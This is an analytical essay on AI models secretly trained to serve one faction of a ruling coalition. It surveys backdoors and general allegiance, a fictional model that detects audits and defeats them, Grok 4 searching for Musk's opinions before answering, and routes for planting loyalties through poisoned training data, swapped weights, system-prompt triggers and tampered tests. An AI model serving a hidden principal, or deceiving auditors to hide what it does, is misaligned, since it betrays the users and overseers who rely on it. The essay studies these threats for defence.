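# Hidden loyalties inserted into shared AI systems by one faction of a ruling coalition

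## What a hidden loyalty is, and how partners in power could use one against each other

An AI model has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance one actor's interests and concealed this from the people who rely on it. Much of the research literature calls this a "secret loyalty" and usually discusses it as a threat to a government, a company's customers or the public. It can also threaten allies who hold or seek power together and depend on one AI system to summarise intelligence, draft orders, give legal advice or run equipment. If one of them, or engineers who answer to him, can have that system trained to put his interests first, the others will keep relying on a system that serves their rival.

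Here, a coalition is the ruling group, a faction is the member or members who turn the group's AI system to their own use, and the faction's partners are everyone else in the group. Nobody has documented a betrayal of this kind. The existing material consists of a definition of hidden loyalty, a detailed fictional account of one, some small test models, and incidents in which commercial chatbots favoured their makers for reasons that remain disputed or unknown.

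### How developers make a model

A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that no programmer writes by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the development of a general-purpose model as a series of overlapping steps, sometimes carried out by different developers, that runs from collecting and cleaning data through training to release, monitoring and updates. The step that uses the most computing power is pretraining, in which computers adjust the weights over a huge number of examples from across the internet until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of a text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of dealing with people.

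Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often with human workers labelling or rating answers. This stage produces most of what users recognise as the assistant's character, such as answering questions, following instructions and refusing some requests. Hidden behaviour could enter during pretraining or fine-tuning through examples that somebody planted, which researchers call poisoned data.

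At deployment, the developer puts the model's weights on servers and lets people send it requests. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a page or more of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anyone with access to the prompt can read it and quickly change it, but nobody can read a goal directly from the billions of numbers that make up the weights. When coalition members share one system, all their answers come from the same weights, so a tendency trained into the weights affects every partner, whatever instructions each writes for their own office.

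Developers keep training a model after release and replace it within months. The old model may help build its successor by writing code, producing training examples or grading answers. A faction that wants an advantage for years would therefore need the hidden loyalty to survive this further training and pass into the successor.

### Narrow triggers and general allegiance

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Davidson, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. A summary of the paper, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have intentionally caused the model to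 serve the principal. This condition matters because models can favour their makers without anyone having planned it. Hidden loyalty also differs from emergent misalignment because it requires a principal. In emergent misalignment, a model acquires harmful tendencies that serve no particular person and that its developers never wanted.

Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a loyalty concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. In a ruling coalition, a loyalty may be hidden from the public but known to every partner, as when the members agree to conceal that a system serves the coalition. A faction could then add a second loyalty, hidden from its partners too, by training the system to rank one member above the rest. The secrecy the partners agreed to would make this harder for them to discover, because it keeps away outsiders who might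 have noticed.

Kwon and colleagues classify hidden loyalties along two dimensions. The first, activation breadth, is how widely the loyalty switches on. It may stay dormant until a particular password or signal appears, or the model may look for a chance to help the principal in every interaction. The second, the breadth of the action space, is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single act the trainer fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal.

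A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is close to what security researchers have long called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger (a word, a date, a situation) appears. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, gives the example of a model that inserts vulnerable code when a request mentions the year 2026. Such a model needs no information about who benefits. In a coalition, the equivalent might be a command system that stops accepting the defence minister's orders after it receives a certain phrase.

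General allegiance requires much more of the model. The trainer supplies a goal, such as advancing one person's interests, without having to specify the acts or foresee the occasions for them. According to Kwon, the model must then be able to represent who the principal is and what he wants, recognise when a situation offers an opening, judge whether acting would risk discovery, and pick an act that suits the moment. For example, a finance minister who asks for a briefing before a budget fight with the principal might get one that is competent and polite but slightly worse than it could have been. In an intermediate case, the model waits for a password and then pursues the principal's interests by its own judgement.

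A faction's choice between a trigger and a general allegiance depends partly on access to the system. A trigger is useful only to someone who can still deliver it, so partners who shut the faction out in time make it useless, perhaps without ever learning that it existed. Until it is triggered, the system treats everyone alike and gives the partners little to notice. A general allegiance keeps working after the person it serves loses access, but it has to act in ordinary business, among people who know each other's interests well, and any of those acts could make one of them suspicious. The technical evidence covers only the narrow end of this range. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models of a narrow loyalty (models given a known hidden behaviour so that others can try to find it). Kwon and colleagues list test models across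 the full range of both dimensions as future work.

An open loyalty differs politically from a hidden one because the other partners can respond to it. Developers often set out how a model should behave in a model specification or "constitution" and train the model towards it. If that document told the model to put one member of the coalition first, his partners could read the clause and object, demand something in return or leave. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones are designed to evade such oversight and call for technical defences.

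In practice the distinction can be unclear. A specification may be so long and vague that its conflicts resolve in one person's favour without any sentence to that effect, and the people who notice may be his own supporters. Instructions in a system prompt are the easiest to expose. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at Elon Musk's company xAI, confirmed a change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok that instructed it to refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A coalition member can also gain an advantage without any loyalty in the weights, by keeping for himself a stronger or less restricted system than his partners get.

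### The chief executive and the oversight committee

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a work of fiction from the AI Futures Project, is the fullest published description of a hidden loyalty at work among people who think they share power. Alex Kastner wrote it in October 2025 as a variation on *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast in story form.

The story opens in July 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its chief executive expects the government to take control of AI away from him. While he still has wide powers inside the company, he uses an unrestricted AI assistant to train OpenBrain's models to pursue his interests but appear to follow the company's specification. The President then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, including the chief executive. The committee decides by vote, and he loses his special access.

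Officially, he is now one of several members. Some of the others consider grabbing more power for themselves, but the current model, Agent-4, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 also builds its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the same loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a loyalty being passed on, in a chain that runs from a company's chief executive to military systems that stage a coup.

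In early 2028 the government folds the rival AI companies' computing power into OpenBrain's project and presents this as a partnership. The rival executives dislike and distrust OpenBrain's chief executive, and they demand that their own AI systems audit Agent-5 for hidden behaviour. The government agrees. But Agent-5 is by then far more capable than its examiners. It recognises the tests and defeats them, so the audit finds nothing. The rivals still do not believe the results, but to the committee their doubts look like envy, which is partly true. From then on Agent-5 writes everybody's speeches but writes better ones for the chief executive, and it sabotages his competitors at decisive moments. In the end he rules through a president who has no real power.

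Two features of the plot matter for coalitions generally. First, the chief executive plants the loyalty before the committee exists, so his partners inherit a system that already works against them, and they cannot fix that by voting carefully. Second, the committee's members take advice from the system they are supposed to oversee, including on whether to move against one another. Kastner does not pursue the second point very far. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project post asks for another version, in which a power struggle breaks out within the committee itself.

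Because the story is fiction, it can show that its steps are consistent with one another, and that consistency depends on Kastner's starting assumptions. He assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend (assumption A), and that confidently checking which goals a system has is harder, so nobody catches the plot (assumption B). Assumption B could hold because the tests are too weak, or because institutions fail to run tests that would have worked. The story also requires a single company with a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants to take over.

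Kastner admits a tension between claiming that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend and claiming that nobody can tell what goals a system has. He reports that holding both views seems fairly common at frontier AI companies, though safety researchers there tend to be more pessimistic about the first, which he thinks might well be false. The tension eases somewhat when a faction has planted a trigger, because the faction can test the trigger while its partners have to search for it without knowing what it is. With general allegiance this advantage mostly disappears, because there is no trigger to test and the faction must judge the model by its conduct, as everyone else does. Kastner recognizes that his own villain, a chief executive, would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, because an AI that serves him looks the same from the outside as one that exploits him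 before turning on him.

The AI Futures team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over. They cover every way AI could help, with or without a hidden loyalty. The team says the chance is higher if it includes a group of several people seizing power. These are personal judgements, and the essay gives no model or data to support them. They also do not cover how often one member of such a group would betray the others.

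A copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong drew a different objection. One reader doubted that slight sabotage and slightly biased media could multiply the chief executive's odds of dominating the world by more than about ten, which would still leave him unlikely to succeed if his odds were low to begin with. The reader made an exception only for an AI with wildly superhuman political skill. Another reader thought that even a less capable model could sway a company from within by biasing the experiments its leaders rely on, and suggested that the 2023 struggle over OpenAI's board could have ended differently. The doubt about mass persuasion is fair, but it applies less to a coalition, where a handful of people decide and a single misleading assessment can settle a vote.

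### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The nearest real incident, which involved no known plot, came in July 2025, when users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The visible record of its reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, with a remark that his stance could provide context given his influence. It then answered "Israel". The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango (*xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

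Willison looked for an instruction that would explain this and found none. Grok's system prompt, which the model repeated freely, included a direction to seek sources representing all sides of a controversy. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Another user reported a run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison with a table. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and drew on this when asked for an opinion.

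xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. xAI had already written in the system prompt that this was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. It now added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

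Outsiders had little to check this account against, because xAI had released the model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Independent research makes the explanation plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which company had made them, sometimes falsely, and the models preferred the company that matched the identity they were given, even a fictitious one. A cue about its origin can therefore be enough to bias a model, even if no one trained it to defer.

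Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one individual's views, but Willison's results varied, so that word is a little too strong. The episode does show that a publicly released model can defer to one powerful man even though neither its instructions nor its maker's documents mention this deference. A faction planting a loyalty would presumably make sure that no search for the principal's name appeared on the screen.

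Researchers have since found subtler favouritism at more companies. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how kindly each answer treated the company concerned. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more kindly than the other companies, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. They found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta and Google. The largest effect, xAI's, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total partiality, and could be detected only by comparing many conversations statistically. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended any of this.

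That uncertainty would be useful to a faction. Suppose a partner runs this kind of comparison on the coalition's shared system and finds that it favors one member. If that member's company built the system, he can plausibly answer that models develop such biases without anyone putting them there.

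## When betraying a partner through the shared system pays

A faction that could plant a hidden loyalty would still have to decide whether the prize justified the risk. Nobody has data on such a decision, but political scientists have studied how rulers and their allies betrayed each other before AI, and game theorists have worked out how people with given aims would behave when neither side can trust the other. The worked examples here use invented numbers to show how much each consideration affects the decision, and the numbers are not estimates.

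### Why partners in power cannot bind themselves

Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that two conditions shape the politics of dictatorships: no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, and either side may settle a dispute by violence. A dictator rarely has the resources to rule alone, so he governs with what Svolik calls a ruling coalition. He could gain by taking power from its members, and only their threat to replace him deters him.

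Allies often carry out that threat. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost office by non-constitutional means, and Svolik could establish how for 303 of them. Insiders, meaning people from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205 (68 per cent). Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Because Svolik left out natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by ruling bodies, the 68 per cent is not the chance that any given dictator will fall to his allies. The count also omits betrayals by leaders, because a leader who strips his allies of power stays in office.

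That opposite betrayal usually happens in stages. The leader starts as first among equals, as Stalin did, and takes a little more than his share. His allies could rebel, but they may not, because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed. After several such grabs he is too strong for them to remove. Svolik expects this to be rare but to happen in all kinds of dictatorship. He distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies cannot. Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qaddafi and Stalin all became established autocrats, and their inner circles never overthrew them.

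A leader cannot solve the problem by promising not to betray his partners. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, points out that a leader needs supporters to win power, and that they help him because they expect a reward. Once he has beaten his rivals, he is tempted to keep the reward for himself. If he could do so without consequences, his supporters should foresee this and refuse to help him.

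Myerson models the ruler of an island who collects its income and needs captains to fight off challengers, who arrive at random. To keep the ruler from cheating the captains, Myerson has them meet at a court. If the ruler cheats one of them, all of them hear of it and none will fight for him again. He will therefore pay them as long as ruling with their support is worth more to him than keeping all the income until the next challenger arrives and finds him undefended. Suppose the island yields 1 a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, and the ruler discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Suppose also that the captains take 30 per cent of the income and give him an even chance of winning each fight. His position is then worth 3.5 if he pays them and 3.33 if he cheats them, so he has only a slight incentive to pay.

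The lack of enforcement also determines which coalitions hold together. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a group in which any members who together hold enough of its power can expel the others, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop there. Suppose three members have power 3, 4 and 5, and expelling someone takes more than half of the group's power. Any two of them could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker, so the weaker has good reason not to join in. All three stay, even if they don't like or trust each other. If one member has more power than the other two combined, that member can expel both and rule alone.

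### What a hidden loyalty changes

These restraints work only if the partners can see roughly how strong each of them is. Suppose the strongest member of the group of three has the shared AI system trained to serve him, and its hidden support adds 3 to his power of 5. He now has 8 against his partners' combined 7, but they still think he has 5 and needs one of them.

Similarly, if an AI system on Myerson's island secretly gives the ruler the same even chance against challengers that his captains gave him, he can keep all the income and still survive half the fights. Cheating is now worth 5 to him, compared with 3.5 for honesty. The captains do not know that their threat to stop fighting for him no longer deters him. If they also rely on the system for their messages and briefings, they may not hear that he has cheated one of them.

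Formal institutions protect partners less against a hidden loyalty than against an ordinary power grab. Svolik finds that institutions such as politburos and ruling councils stabilise dictatorships because regular meetings and formal rules help allies notice when a leader oversteps, but the allies still need the strength to punish him. In China, according to Svolik, collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose coalitions were evenly balanced, but had failed to constrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. A partner with a seat on an AI oversight committee but no access to the model's weights or to the engineers who train it has little of that access. The committee also could not detect a hidden loyalty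 from its own minutes.

A faction that uses an AI system also needs fewer accomplices. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan interviews a co-author of Forethought's report on the subject. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to describe a military coup as a problem of expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters must persuade each unit that the others have already accepted the new rulers. To do this, they have to approach officers beforehand, any of whom might report the plot. Davidson thinks capable AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs. He also thinks a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine-tenths were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

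A faction can insert a loyalty before it has decided to betray anyone. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project story puts off deciding whether and how to use the one he has planted. He fears being pushed aside, and the story's notes cite J. Robert Oppenheimer as a precedent. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after the US government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation. A partner with no wish to rule alone could therefore want a hidden loyalty as insurance, but the other partners would have no way to tell this from preparation for a coup.

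A faction that holds a hidden loyalty in reserve still risks discovery. Davidson points out that if someone has stored the model's weights, a test invented five years later could expose a loyalty that every earlier test had missed. That risk lasts as long as a copy of the weights exists.

### A threshold for the chance of detection

Put sole control of the coalition's power at 1, and let *s* be the faction's present share. If nobody detects the loyalty, it succeeds with probability *r* and gives the faction everything; otherwise it fails unnoticed and the faction keeps *s*. An undetected loyalty is therefore worth

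W = r + (1 − r)s.

If the partners detect it, the faction gets *c*. This can be negative, because prison or death is worse than having no share of power. When *d* is the chance of detection over the whole life of the loyalty, inserting it is worth (1 − d)W + dc, and staying honest is worth *s*. Insertion pays if

d < (W − s) / (W − c).

If a faction holds half the power, its loyalty works seven times in ten, and the punishment is −1, then W is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The faction expects to gain 0.35 from an undetected loyalty and would lose 1.5 if caught. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 0.35/1.85, or about 19 per cent. Betrayal pays if the faction thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that.

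| Faction's share (s) | Chance that the loyalty works (r) | Result if caught (c) | Insertion pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −1 | 7% |

The risk a faction can accept depends heavily on the punishment. If a caught faction only loses its share, it can accept more than twice the risk. A partner with a fifth of the power has more to win and less to lose than one with four-fifths, so he will take a much larger risk, provided he can get a loyalty into the system at all. *r* is the hardest value to know, since it depends on whether a trained loyalty does what its owner wants and survives later training.

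The closest published model to this calculation is in Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), where a dictator's lieutenant chooses during a coup or an uprising between staying loyal and taking a bribe from the challengers. He can be punished for betrayal only if the challenge fails, because a fallen dictator cannot punish anyone. He may mistake a weak challenge for a strong one, and the better he is at telling them apart, the smaller the bribe he needs. If strong and weak challenges are equally common, a lieutenant who recognises half the weak ones will betray for a reward worth half the punishment, and one who recognises nine in ten will betray for a reward worth a tenth of it. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain why dictators appoint loyal but mediocre subordinates. A faction with a secretly loyal AI system might gain a competent lieutenant's advantage, because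 the system could give it more accurate information than its partners have about who is weak and when.

### The fear of being betrayed first

So far the faction has assumed that its partner is honest. Suppose it instead thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the partner has already planted a loyalty of his own, which also has a 70 per cent chance of working, and that the loser gets nothing. If the partner is honest, honesty is still worth 0.5 to the faction. If he has planted a loyalty, the faction keeps its half only when that loyalty fails, so honesty is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The average is 0.325. Replacing *s* with 0.325 in the formula and keeping W at 0.85 raises the threshold from 19 to about 28 per cent. Fear of betrayal alone therefore makes the faction willing to run about 50 per cent more risk, even though its ambition has not grown.

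The 28 per cent figure assumes that a loyalty planted by the partner does not affect the faction's own prospects. In reality it could, because if both sides have planted loyalties and both work, only one side can end up with everything. Suppose a coin toss decides which. Each side then wins with probability 0.455, and they keep their equal shares in the remaining 9 per cent of cases, so planting a loyalty against a partner who has done the same is worth 0.5. Averaged over the even odds that the partner has planted one, W falls to 0.675. Possible betrayal reduces the value of planting a loyalty by exactly as much as it reduces the value of honesty, so the gain from planting one is again 0.35. The threshold is now 21 per cent, and it exceeds 19 only because a faction that expects betrayal has less to lose if its partners catch it.

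If both factions insert loyalties, even a coin toss may be too optimistic an estimate of each side's chances. Two loyalties trained into the same weights could interfere with each other. The faction that trains last might overwrite the other's work, which would give each side a reason to wait rather than act first. A system with both loyalties might also behave strangely enough to prompt an investigation that exposes both.

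The small difference that remains can still matter. Under the coin-toss rule, a faction's threshold is about 23 per cent if it is certain that its partner has planted a loyalty, and 19 per cent if it trusts its partner. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, two partners who trust each other will both stay honest, but two who are each convinced that the other has betrayed them will both insert loyalties. A rumour could therefore move a coalition from mutual honesty to mutual betrayal without any change in the technology or in anyone's ambitions.

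### Cheating and checking

The chance of detection depends on how often the partners check, which depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the partners always check and the checks are good enough, the faction stays honest. The partners are then spending resources on searches that find nothing, so they stop. With nobody checking, the faction inserts a loyalty, which gives the partners a reason to check again. Neither constant cheating nor constant checking lasts, so each side ends up acting unpredictably.

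Suppose the faction and its partners play the game afresh, with the earlier numbers, each time the coalition adopts a new model. A check finds a planted loyalty half the time and reduces the partners' payoff by 0.02, or two per cent of the value of sole control. The faction is indifferent between honesty and insertion when its chance of detection is 19 per cent, so in equilibrium the partners check about 38 per cent of new models. An undetected loyalty reduces the partners' payoff by 0.35 on average, since it has a 70 per cent chance of taking their half. The partners are therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when the faction plants a loyalty in about 11 per cent of models, which is its equilibrium rate.

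Harsher punishment reduces how much the partners have to check, but not how often the faction cheats, because the rate of cheating depends on what makes the partners willing to check. If being caught means only the loss of one's share (c = 0), the partners have to check 82 per cent of models, compared with 38 per cent under the harsher punishment. Cheaper or better checks do reduce cheating. If a check costs half as much, cheating falls by half, to under 6 per cent.

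If a check finds fewer than 19 per cent of planted loyalties, the faction will insert one even when the partners check every model. To deter it, the partners need a better test or a heavier punishment.

The partners can do better than this equilibrium if they can bind themselves. If they commit to examining, say, 40 per cent of models at random, and nobody can cancel the checks when they keep finding nothing, the faction's best reply is to stay honest every time. But ruling groups find this kind of commitment hard to make, and a faction that expects to cheat will be the first to object to the expense. With several partners, each may also free-ride, since it benefits from checks that another pays for.

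### Reasons to hold back

In the worked example, sole control is worth twice as much as an equal half, which may be far too high. Partners bring money, expertise, legal authority and followers, and some of this disappears with them. If ruling alone is worth 0.8 instead of 1, the threshold in the main example falls from 19 to about 12 per cent. At 0.5, a faction gains nothing from betrayal and would take no risk to attempt it. Egorov and Sonin cite research arguing that "winner-take-all" misdescribes many non-democratic regimes, where factions that cannot defeat one another settle into a balance. They also cite evidence that purges during China's Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre ones.

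AI could weaken this argument, because the same system that makes betrayal possible may also do some of what the partners did. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that needed the rest of society to cooperate. Dissatisfaction was so widespread that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. He thinks a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace people who refuse to cooperate. But a popular leader's following or a lawful claim to office would be harder to automate than a ministry's paperwork.

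A faction that is exposed may also lose more than its share in the coalition. In Myerson's model of a ruler's court, a single credible complaint turns every captain against the ruler at once. This requires the captains to believe the complaint and to know that the others believe it too. In Davidson's account of coups, a minority can win because members of the majority don't know what the others think. A partner who finds signs of a hidden loyalty has the same problem, because he must convince people who may depend on the suspect or think he wants the suspect's place. He might also prefer to keep the discovery to himself and demand something in return for his silence.

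Discovery can even leave the other partners weaker. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a coup, whether it succeeds or fails, temporarily reduces the elite's ability to act together against the dictator and gives him a chance to consolidate power. Koga supports this with data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. This suggests that a coalition leader may use the exposure of a junior partner's plot to purge the other partners. If the leader is the exposed plotter, Koga's evidence is less useful, because the partners' response depends on whether they can still remove him. If they cannot, he loses little from exposure. If he would lose only a fifth of his half share, then under the formula he should go ahead unless the chance of detection is above 78 per cent.

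The faction could be restrained more by its own doubts about the system than by its partners. Kastner's villain could not tell whether a system was loyal or would later turn on him. Filan raised the same problem with Davidson, arguing that even a company head who was 95 per cent confident in the system would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of losing an already comfortable life.

The formula can include this doubt by assigning the faction −1 if the loyalty works but the system turns out to serve itself, the same payoff as if its partners had caught it. If a working loyalty has a one-in-twenty chance of ending this way, W falls from 0.85 to 0.78 and the threshold from 19 to about 16 per cent. If the chance is one in four, W falls to 0.5, which the faction already has, so insertion gains it nothing even if detection is impossible.

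Davidson was not persuaded that the doubt would be so large. He said a company could have its own evidence about a model's goals, including tests it had never trained the model to pass, while training it to pass outsiders' weaker tests. He also argued that a company willing to release a model had already accepted some risk of hidden goals, and that training in a loyalty need not add much to that risk. Filan replied that someone planning a coup would have to spread the system further and faster than otherwise, particularly in the military, and would be risking more on it. Davidson agreed that this gave some hope, but only to the extent that companies worry about hidden goals, and he expected them to release their systems widely anyway.

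## Which insiders could insert a hidden loyalty

The calculations above assumed that a faction can insert a loyalty into the shared system. In practice, only some people can change a model, and most changes leave a record that others could read. No one has studied how this access works inside a real coalition, so the evidence here comes from analysts' descriptions of how AI companies operate, an experiment on poisoned training data, and the companies' own reports on using AI to do AI research.

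### Where someone could change the model

The table assumes that one partner's company or ministry builds and runs the system and the other partners only use it.

| Where the change happens | Who has access | What record a change leaves | Who normally sees that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who publishes text online; staff who collect and filter the data | Stored copies with sources and dates, if the developer keeps them | Data and security staff |
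| Fine-tuning | Engineers who run this training; firms that supply examples | Versions of the data, changes to code, logs of training runs | A small team at the developer |
| Stored weights | Engineers who maintain storage and servers | Weights that no longer match their digital fingerprint | Whoever holds the original fingerprint |
| Privileged instructions | Staff who may edit the system prompt or the model specification | An edit history in plain language | Everyone with permission to read it |
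| Filters, tests and monitors | Staff who build and run them | Changes to code; failures on known bad examples | The evaluation team |

Under this arrangement, partners who only use the system would see at most the instructions, unless they had negotiated access to more of these records.

Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, because so much of the data comes from the public web. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its model R1. As a result, users could get past the model's safety rules. The paper calls this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or whether the developer uses it.

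Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A few hundred of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, so that a larger model would need proportionately more planted text.

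Producing gibberish on cue is a very simple hidden behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant faults in code or disable safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the experiment cannot show this. They also doubt that pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. An insider who works on the data does not have that problem, so in a coalition it matters more whether documents can teach a model to serve a person than how few are needed.

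Fine-tuning gives an insider more control. Most fine-tuning data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less strictly than web text because they worry more about outside attackers. Even a complete record of the data may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI model failed to filter out planted examples after the researchers had told it how the attack worked and what the result looked like.

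Someone with access to the stored weights could replace the finished model with an altered copy. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson suspects that leading companies do not yet reliably prevent this, and he thinks that until they do, it is probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal system. It is also the easiest change to detect. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if the weights do, and any partner who keeps a copy of the fingerprint can check the system in use against it. But a match shows only that the weights have not changed since the developer took the fingerprint, so the check would miss a loyalty inserted during training. Banerjee and Aarne add that checking weights during training is much harder, because they change constantly and there is no stable version to compare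 them with.

Davidson also thinks it more likely than not that, by the time such attacks become catastrophic, companies will record all their training data in a form nobody can alter, partly because AI will have sped up the engineering. This assumes that the company wants to catch the culprit. If the company's head belongs to the faction, he may decide against keeping such records even if the engineering is ready.

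Privileged instructions, such as system prompts, are a poor place to hide a loyalty because colleagues can read them. They are more useful to a faction that has already put a loyalty that responds to a trigger into the weights, because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a system prompt could contain the trigger. Partners who want to shut a faction out therefore have to remove its permission to edit the prompt as well as its access to the weights.

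Staff who control the filters and tests could help a faction without touching the model, by hiding a colleague's tampering. Banerjee and Aarne suggest periodically testing the filters with known bad examples. They also suggest dividing the work so that almost no one understands the whole process, but admit that this slows people down and gives a lot of power to the few who do.

### Engineers, leaders and leaders with AI staff

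Engineers acting for themselves can do the technical work directly, and Banerjee and Aarne note that they attract less attention than an executive who takes an interest in the same files. But they cannot change the company's rules, and a hidden loyalty is of limited use to someone without a seat in the coalition. For example, an engineer who can make the finance minister's briefings slightly worse still needs a way to benefit from doing so.

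The engineer seems more likely to work for one of the partners, though not necessarily the one in charge of the developer. Banerjee and Aarne warn that foreign intelligence services may recruit company staff, and a partner who runs the coalition's security service could likewise recruit staff at a company that another partner owns. The law may deter such a recruit less than one might expect. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under computer-fraud law, and as far as they know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access.

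A leader who runs the developer has the opposite problem. He has the authority but probably lacks the skill or the time to do the work himself, and everyone he recruits becomes a witness. Suppose each accomplice has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away over the lifetime of the loyalty, independently of the others, and the partners have no other way of finding out. With four accomplices, the risk of exposure is 18.5 per cent, just below the 19 per cent at which insertion stops being worthwhile in the main example. A fifth accomplice raises it to almost 23 per cent. People who refuse to join also add to the risk, because the leader has had to tell them something about the plot. Accomplices may later ask for more money. They may also train the system to serve themselves, which a leader who cannot evaluate the work would struggle to notice.

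Davidson and his co-authors, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argue that AI could remove these witnesses. When Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025, the three thought it would be very difficult to secretly insert a hidden loyalty into a prominent system, because it took so much technical labour. They expect this to change once AI systems can do AI research. The head of a company could ask for unrestricted and unmonitored use of the best models, for example by saying it made him more productive, and employees would find it hard to refuse. As AI systems replaced the company's researchers, fewer people would see how it built its models. He could then tell his AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on.

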